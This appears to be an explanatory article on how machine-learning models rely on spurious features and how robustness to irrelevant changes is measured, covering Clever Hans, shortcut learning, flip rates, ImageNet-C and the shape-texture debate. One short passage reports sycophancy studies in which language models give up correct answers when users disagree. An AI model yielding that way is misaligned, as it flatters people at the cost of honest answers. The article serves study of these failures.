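# Sensitivity of machine-learning models to irrelevant input changes and spurious features, and how it is measured

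## What makes a feature irrelevant, and how reliance on it is measured

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. It is sensitive to an irrelevant feature when its output changes with something that should not affect the answer, such as the background of the photograph or the punctuation of the question. This sensitivity is hard to notice because a model can depend heavily on such a feature and still score well on ordinary tests. Psychologists encountered the same problem long before computers existed, with a horse called Clever Hans, and machine-learning researchers still name the problem after him.

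Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. He answered questions about sums, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that no trickery was involved. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

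Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. His cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up, too slightly for most onlookers to notice, and Hans stopped. The rule "tap until the head moves" works whenever someone who knows the answer is in view. This was normally the case at exhibitions, so more exhibitions of the same sort would only have added to Hans's record of correct answers.

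In modern terms, a *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the correct answer, here the numeral on the card. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the correct answer in some data but does not determine it, here the jerk of the head. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on spurious features that works on the usual test data but fails when the correlation no longer holds. An *irrelevant perturbation* is a change to the input that does not change the correct answer, such as hiding the questioner. *Accuracy* is the share of test items that a model answers correctly, and *perturbation robustness* is how little its outputs change under irrelevant perturbations.

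In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the position of the shapes no longer matched their category. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score equally high on a test set from the same source as the training set, so accuracy on that test set alone cannot show which rule the network uses.

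### Irrelevant to which task

The people who set a task decide which features are irrelevant to it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation between a feature and the target as spurious if people don't consider that feature relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A lake behind the bird is spurious if the aim is to classify by the bird's own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify the same photographs by habitat, the lake becomes relevant and the bird's shape becomes spurious.

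The same authors distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a larger and more careful sample would still contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were gathered, and such a sample should remove it.

Surveys of this field mostly share their examples but disagree about the definition of a spurious feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it statistically. Each training item has some attribute that is "non-predictive" of its label, and the same attribute occurs with more than one label. For example, grass appears mostly behind cows but sometimes behind camels, and a model that relies on the grass gets those camels wrong. Steinmann and colleagues reply that a spurious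 feature can occur with the label every time, and that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious. This objection looks correct. Position predicted the label perfectly in the star and moon pictures, and a definition that requires exceptions would exclude such cases, where the training data contain no examples that would correct a model's reliance on the spurious feature.

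Other authors define spuriousness by causes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the stored memories of AI agents, uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and treats an association as spurious when it reflects no arrow. This is close to the usual meaning in statistics, but a correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Moving the sea would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is causally spurious, yet it is stable and could be used to predict tides fairly well. A genuine cause can also be an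 unreliable predictor. If A causes B and B causes C, then A is a genuine cause of C, but as Steinmann and colleagues note, predicting C from A fails as soon as something else intervenes on C.

In practice, machine-learning researchers decide whether a correlation is spurious by what they want from a model. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it does not generalize to unseen data (44% of papers), followed by its being irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike what a human would use (18%); a paper could give several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", and they find each reason underspecified. Any correlation fails in some conceivable set of data, so requiring a model to generalize means little unless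 researchers specify which data it should generalize to. Comparing a model with humans assumes a settled account of human vision, but some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies. Even relevance depends on which labels are available. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a picture of a person holding up a fish is labelled "tench", and the person counts as background because the list of labels includes no "angler" or "person".

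The two views conflict less over measurement than they seem to. Someone has to define the task, and that definition determines which changes to an input leave the correct answer unchanged. Whether a model depends on a particular feature is then a causal question about the model. Anyone with access to the model can intervene on its input by changing the feature and running the model again. This is possible even though, as Bell and Wang rightly argue, researchers with a fixed set of photographs cannot intervene on the world the photographs came from.

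### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so as to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. The standard objective is the average loss over the training data,

$$L_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $f(x)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. As Ye and colleagues observe, the spurious attribute does not figure in this expression, and so the optimization has no reason to avoid it. Any feature that predicts the label brings the loss down. An average also hides the cost, because the items on which a shortcut fails may be few; hence the practice of reporting worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test items where the model does worst, with groups defined by label and spurious feature together.

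Agents that use tools can também rely on irrelevant features, as image classifiers do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) when to search the web and when to run Python code. In training, the factual questions, which typically needed a search, came with a particular pair of answer tags, and the mathematics questions, which needed code, did not. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool. The tags had predicted the right tool throughout training, and nothing in the rewards indicated that they were irrelevant formatting.

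This explains why a model may use a spurious feature, but not why it would prefer one when a core feature is equally available. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first and sometimes to learn nothing more. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Shah and colleagues in 2020. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle: a zero with a car for one class, a one with a truck for the other. Either half alone predicted the class perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their output. Larger networks, ensembles and several training methods meant to improve robustness did not change this. However, the 2026 paper's analysis of the networks' weights recovers attention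 to the vehicle half, so a feature with no influence on the output may still have affected the weights.

Some theory supports the idea that order of learning matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a network, that the spurious feature is learned faster than the core feature early in training if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}.$$

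Here $\beta^{s}$ and $\beta^{c}$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ reflects how often the spurious feature goes with the label. At $\alpha=0.5$ the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. At $\alpha=0.95$ it holds once the spurious feature is only about 1.11 times as strong as the core one. The theorem covers only the early stage of training, and real networks need not follow the simplified model. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, collects evidence from more realistic models that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how features vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. It also reports that language models develop a component early in training that predicts a word from the one before it.

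Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network should move on from a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is the length of its description plus the length of whatever is still needed to specify the labels once the rule is known:

$$\text{cost}(h)=L(h)+L(D\mid h).$$

A shortcut has a short description, but each exception lengthens it, and exceptions accumulate as the data grow. To use invented numbers, if the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the core rule takes 1,100, but the core rule saves a quarter of a bit per training item, the core rule gives the shorter total description after 4,000 items. If the shortcut has no exceptions, as with the digits and vehicles, the core rule saves nothing per item and the shortcut's description stays shorter however much data is added.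 Collecting more data therefore helps only if the new data contain exceptions. Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks adopted features in the same order as ideal compressors on a partly synthetic benchmark. They also predict the reverse effect in some regimes, where additional data lead a network to adopt complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

The source of this bias toward simplicity is unsettled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an argument that it comes from the design of the networks rather than the training procedure, since networks with random weights already favour simple functions. *Position* raises a third possibility, that networks favour the most frequent patterns and that simple patterns happen to be the most frequent, either in nature or because of how we collect data. Models can also learn shortcuts for reasons other than simplicity.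 Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned spurious features that were no easier than the relevant ones, and note that shortcuts also have an advantage when the relevant features are noisier.

### The two basic tests

Pfungst used both of the methods that later work depends on. With the blinders, he gave the horse the same problem twice, once with the questioner hidden and once with him in view. In the trials where nobody knew the answer, the questioner was visible, but his movements no longer indicated the right number.

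The blinder experiment corresponds to the paired test. The researcher takes an item $x$, makes a version $x'$ that differs in one irrelevant respect, runs the model on both and compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$. Each item serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between items don't affect the comparison. If the output changes more than it would by chance, the model depends on whatever the researcher altered. Language models' outputs can also vary by chance. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that sending a model the same requests in a different order changed the grade of about 6% of its answers on a set of hard mathematics problems. Any claimed effect has to be larger than this kind of background variation.

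A paired test can mislead if the alteration changes more or less than intended. An irrelevant sentence inserted into a question also makes the question longer, and the length may be what affects the answer. Pfungst could rule out discomfort from the blinders as the cause of Hans's failures, because Hans was right 89% of the time when he wore them but could still see the questioner. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders had the opposite problem, because in many trials nobody could be sure what Hans had seen. He was right in 24% of the 25 trials where the questioner was hidden and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten wanted to count both groups together, which gives about 53% and makes Hans appear to do quite well without seeing the questioner.

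Even with controls, researchers can test only the features they think of. Steinmann and colleagues list this as the general weakness of perturbation methods, which need expert knowledge to pick out the relevant changes. A model that is unaffected by every change tested may still depend on an untested feature.

The other basic test changes the collection of items instead of editing individual ones. The researcher gathers items in which the usual correlation is absent or reversed, such as photographs of cows on beaches, and compares accuracy on them with accuracy on ordinary items. This introduces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. The items can be natural, so that editing can't distort the result, and the test directly measures how badly the model does when the correlation fails. However, it may not identify the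 cause of a drop in accuracy, because photographs of cows on beaches may differ from photographs of cows in fields in distance, light and angle as well as in the grass. Good accuracy on the new items also doesn't prove that the model relies on relevant features, because a different shortcut may still work on them.

Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should have a clear shift, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The last requirement is sensible for anyone who wants to improve models, but items chosen because models fail on them cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use.

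Since the weaknesses of the two tests differ, it makes sense to combine them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in programs that classify text, starts with real items in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For a cue $b$ associated with the label $k$, it computes

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat{y}=k \mid b\text{ present},\ y\neq k),$$

the rate at which the model predicts $k$ on items where $k$ is wrong, and compares this with the rate when the cue is absent. Only cues that raise the rate significantly go on to the next stage, which edits texts to check whether the cue itself is responsible. The screening needs no new text and thins out the candidates; the editing then deals with attribution.

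### Average-case and worst-case changes

Two studies can apply the paired test to the same model and report wildly different results because they chose their perturbations differently. An average-case study draws changes without regard to the model, for instance by adding random noise to photographs or by picking prompt formats at random, and reports how often the output changes. A worst-case study searches for the change that does the most damage. For a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, and writing $x_{\delta}$ for the input after change $\delta$, the two quantities for a single item are

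$$\text{average case}=P_{\delta\sim\Delta}\big(f(x_{\delta})\neq f(x)\big),\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_{\delta})\neq f(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that there are 100 ways of formatting a question and that exactly one of them changes the answer. The average-case figure is 1% and the worst-case figure is 100%. Both are correct. An ordinary user who happens upon a format cares about the former, and somebody defending a system against an attacker cares about the latter.

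Worst-case changes constructed to fool a particular model are called adversarial examples. In images, they can be too small for people to see. Geirhos and colleagues regard a successful attack that preserves the input's meaning as a sign that something like shortcut learning may be happening. They treat ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs that several leading models misclassified, as a worst-case test made from natural material. Failure on either kind of test shows that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how often people will encounter it.

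### Counting what changed

Suppose a researcher has run a model on $N$ items before and after a perturbation. Let $L$ be the number of answers lost (right before, wrong after), $G$ the number gained (wrong before, right after), and $W$ the number that moved from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Then

$$\text{accuracy change}=\frac{G-L}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{L+G}{N},\qquad \text{output-change rate}=\frac{L+G+W}{N}.$$

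Losses and gains offset each other in the accuracy change but add up in the flip rate, so the flip rate is always at least as large as the size of the accuracy change. The two are equal only when every flip goes in the same direction.

Take two models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the perturbation | 80 | 60 |
| Right after it | 80 | 58 |
| Answers lost | 10 | 2 |
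| Answers gained | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy change | 0 points | −2 points |
| Flip rate | 20% | 2% |

The irrelevant change leaves model A's accuracy the same and slightly lowers model B's, but it alters the correctness of one in five of A's answers and only one in fifty of B's. B is therefore more robust, though less accurate. If the change also switched 4 of A's remaining wrong answers to different wrong answers, A's output-change rate would be 24%. A low flip rate does not by itself make a model good, since a model that gives the same answer to every question has a flip rate of zero, so these figures need to be read together. Models of different accuracy can also be compared by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under a distribution shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

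In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies that store numbers less precisely, and found that losses and gains in correct answers nearly balanced. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, while flip rates reached 13.6%. The balance is surprising because a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while only one change can make a wrong answer right. But small disturbances change wrong answers more easily, because the margin between the probabilities a model gives to its first and second choices tends to be smaller when the answer is wrong. For one large model, Llama2-70b, the margin on a broad multiple-choice exam averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Under one compression scheme, 13.2% of that model's wrong answers changed,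 compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Typically, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers become correct, so the gains roughly offset the losses.

Dutta and colleagues altered the models but not the questions, so their numbers do not apply to perturbed inputs. Gains and losses in correct answers probably still offset each other when a perturbation acts like random noise. When a perturbation pushes towards a particular wrong answer, losses should exceed gains, making the change in accuracy informative again.

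Papers do not all define the flip rate the same way. Dutta and colleagues exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because free-text answers seldom match word for word, so counting these changes would inflate the rate. On multiple-choice tasks, including them raises the rate by 20 to 40%. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which a user challenges a model's first answer, counts every change of answer as a flip, so its overall figure is an output-change rate. It separately reports how often a model changes a correct answer and how often it changes an incorrect one.

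*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied how models give way to users who disagree with them. When the user gave an opinion, one model abandoned its correct answers more readily than its wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When the user only expressed doubt, the same model abandoned its wrong answers more readily, by 17.5 points. A flip rate adds changes from correct answers to changes from wrong ones, so $L$ and $G$ need to be reported separately.

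## Photographs with noise, blur or the wrong texture

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the camera shook, the air was foggy or the file was heavily compressed, so picture quality is an obvious thing to vary in a paired test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet's validation photographs, which fall into 1,000 categories, and damaged each one by computer in 15 ways: three kinds of random noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four effects of weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type of damage comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation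 set.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose these corruptions because they are common in real photographs, so ImageNet-C is an average-case test. They ask researchers not to train networks on the test's corruptions. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one type of blur does not prepare it for other types, so a network trained on the test's own corruptions would look more robust than it is. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C lacks occlusions, translations and rotations.

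### Two measures of corruption error

Raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a fixed baseline, AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the share of photographs that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

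$$\text{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Expressed as a percentage, AlexNet's own score is 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A model that makes few mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones too. Its mCE can then be low even if damage affects it badly. The relative corruption error removes this advantage by first subtracting each model's error on clean photographs:

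$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

This compares how far the model declines with how far AlexNet declines.

This example uses an invented model and, to keep the sums short, only three of the corruptions. The model gets 20% of clean photographs wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Under Gaussian noise, its error rates at the five severities are 45, 60, 75, 87 and 93%, which add up to 360, while AlexNet's real error rates add up to 443. The model's corruption error is 360/443, or 81.3%. Its relative corruption error is calculated after subtracting each model's clean error at all five severities, which gives (360 − 5 × 20)/(443 − 5 × 43.5) = 260/225.5, or 115.3%.

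| | Gaussian noise | Fog | Brightness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error, averaged over severities | 88.6% | 81.9% | 56.5% | |
| Invented model's error, averaged over severities | 72% | 60% | 34% | |
| Corruption error | 81.3% | 73.3% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| Relative corruption error | 115.3% | 104.2% | 107.7% | 109.1% |

The invented model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet under all three corruptions, but each corruption raises its error rate by more points than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. They concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

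That conclusion depends on counting the loss in percentage points. The published figures imply that AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean photographs to about 79% on damaged ones, a loss of 35 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 61%, a loss of 37. But AlexNet started with much lower accuracy, so it lost a larger share of it, about 63% compared with 49% for ResNet-50. By that measure, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. Some other networks improved even when the loss is counted in points, such as ResNeXt-101, a larger design with a relative mCE of 80.1.

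### Flip probability

ImageNet-P, the companion set, tests much smaller changes. Each item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for instance by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of change. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames to which the model gives different labels:

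$$\text{FP}^{f}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i)}_{j})\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right].$$

If a sequence has 31 frames and the label changes three times, its flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. With random noise the frames do not follow on from one another, so the comparison is with the clean original instead. The correct label does not appear in the formula, which makes flip probability an output-change rate in the terms introduced above. (Hendrycks and Dietterich reserve "flip rate" for a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's.)

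ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was gradually growing or shrinking, even though nobody had searched for changes that would fool it. Some networks also rank differently on ImageNet-P than on ImageNet-C. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but flips less often (on average 66.9% of AlexNet's rate, against 72.8%). So a network can be fairly steady under tiny changes and still do badly on heavily damaged pictures. Flip probability can also understate a failure, because a network that switches to a wrong label early in a sequence and keeps it records only one flip.

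### Shape against texture

A high corruption error does not show which features the damage destroyed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that the crucial feature was texture. CNNs (convolutional neural networks), such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, are image models that apply small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Many researchers had assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, much as people seem to.

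Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove most of its texture. The networks did much worse than people, but they had been trained only on photographs and might have failed just because drawings look so different. The researchers therefore made pictures with more natural image statistics, in which shape and texture suggest different objects. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

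The full test, usually called the cue-conflict test, covers 16 everyday categories. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures to make 1,280 images. Manufactured objects often have no characteristic surface, so the "texture" of a bottle was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. Ten people saw each combined image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

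$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control experiment, other participants were told to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but they still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the networks' design or from their training data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% when it was trained on these images, so its design does not force it to prefer texture. But a network can do well on ordinary ImageNet by relying on texture. A modified network that can only combine evidence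 from patches 9 pixels wide had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted images, that figure was only 10.0%.

The effect on robustness was less clear. The study includes ImageNet-C scores for four versions of ResNet-50. The middle two columns below are calculated from those scores and AlexNet's published error rates.

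| Training images | Error on clean photographs | Average error on damaged ones | Points lost | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 61% | 37 | 76.7 |
| Repainted only | 39.8% | 61% | 21 | 77.3 |
| Both | 25.4% | 55% | 29 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 23.3% | 58% | 35 | 73.8 |

Training on repainted images alone did not improve mCE. Relative mCE was much better, working out at about 59, against 105 for ordinary training. But the network loses fewer points on damaged photographs mainly because it is much less accurate on clean ones to begin with. It gets only about as many damaged photographs right as the ordinary network, which is not what most people would want from a robust model. Training on both repainted and ordinary images did improve mCE, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 1.5 points.

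Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gain to shape, because noise and bad weather easily disturb textures but leave an object's outline fairly stable. The results for individual corruptions only partly fit this explanation. The network trained on repainted images alone did better than the ordinary one on Gaussian noise (a corruption error of 71.2 against 79.8) but clearly worse on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7). Blur removes fine texture and leaves the broad outline, so a network that recognised objects by their overall shape should have handled it well. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. Repainting may also help just by adding variety to the training data, regardless of its effect on shape bias.

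### The dispute over texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges this finding and objects to several details of the cue-conflict test. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also covers the white background, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape fills only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

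Their more basic objection is that a network can prefer one cue to another without relying on it. Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well by its outline or its fur. When the two conflict, the network might always follow the fur, because there is more of it in the picture, and so have a shape bias of zero. Yet it would still recognise the cat without the fur. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues say, researchers should remove one feature and see how much accuracy falls.

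They did this with 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The figures below are the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

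| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same network kept when local shape was disrupted. Networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied much more on texture.

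The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. When the researchers measured how much of each feature survived, using a similar filter and the 6 × 6 grid, the filter left about 52% of the texture and the shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Accuracy might have dropped much further if they had removed texture as thoroughly as shape. They acknowledge that suppression is never complete, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Removing one feature at a time can also underestimate reliance when features are interchangeable, because removing only the outline or only the fur would not lower the imagined cat network's accuracy. A supplementary experiment partly addresses this by suppressing two features together. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

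The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, CNNs depend mostly on small-scale detail and not much on the overall arrangement of an object. Geirhos and colleagues call this detail texture, and their definition allows a texture to contain small shapes, as in the picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues call much of the same detail local shape. Their newer results do undermine the stronger claim that CNNs could hardly work without surface pattern, and the practice of treating one shape-bias score as a measure of what a network uses.

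Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias score does not measure how well a network recognises shape or texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The score may therefore rise only because a network has become worse at recognising texture. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNet networks less and less precisely, shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose while ordinary accuracy fell.

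The list of permitted answers also affects the score. Averaged over the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer among all 1,000 ImageNet labels matched the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21% and neither in the remaining 75%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. With the same networks and images but answers restricted to a small set of categories, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture, which gives a shape bias of 40%.

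Many of the images are also hard for people to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. A person who can't tell what the texture is meant to be will answer with the shape, so some of the human preference for shape may come from the way the images were made.

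REFINED-BIAS, a proposed replacement for the cue-conflict test, shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by the rank of the correct label among all the labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. On this test an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to score higher on both shape and texture, which a single ratio can't show. But part of the case for the new test is that its results match what its designers expected of various training methods, for example that adding texture distortions to the training images should increase shape preference. This match supports the test only if those expectations are correct. The shape images and texture images also come from different categories, chosen because their shape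 or texture is distinctive, so a neutral score on these categories may not hold for others, such as cats and elephants.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, may cope with a bad picture because they can sometimes work out the answer from the question. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. All have openly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the largest commercial systems. The benchmark alters images in 49 ways. Forty-two of these come in low, medium and high strengths, and seven are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which makes 133 settings. The test used 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has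 harder questions that call for more reasoning.

They also asked every question without an image. The difference between accuracy with the clean image and accuracy without one, which they call visual gain, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro across the nine models in the main comparison. They then divided the accuracy lost to a corruption by the visual gain, so 100% means that the corrupted image was no more use to the model than no image. They call this ratio "relative corruption error", but it is different from the quantity of the same name in ImageNet-C.

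Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the low-strength settings lowered MMBench scores by a point or less. A few alterations did much more damage, mainly ones that resample or bend the image. The largest drop for any model was 34 points, and the strongest version of the "upsample" alteration removed 65.6% of the visual gain on average. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest this is because most of these models cut an image into small patches, and bending or resampling disturbs the inside of each patch while noise or a change in brightness mostly leaves the layout intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

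Turning the picture upside down lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1, more than most of the high-strength corruptions did. These two results need some caution because the changes are irrelevant only to some questions. Inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car, and turning the picture upside down changes which of two objects is higher up. In such cases, a model that describes the altered picture accurately will be marked wrong.

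The benchmark also reports an mCE in the style of ImageNet-C, with Gemma-3-12B replacing AlexNet as the baseline for MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9. But on clean images it gets 9.3% of the questions wrong and Gemma gets 14.7% wrong, so its error rate is 63% of Gemma's even without corruption. Its mCE therefore almost entirely reflects its higher accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative measure because of this same problem.

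### When accuracy rises and the answers get worse

A model's final choice can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change a lot. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built the Bench-C test to examine those probabilities. From 4,000 multiple-choice questions they kept 849, favouring those that differed from one another in content and those on which three small models' answers varied as the image got worse. They then applied 19 types of corruption at five severities, producing 80,655 damaged image-question pairs, and tested 13 models. Because of how they selected the questions, the results can't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

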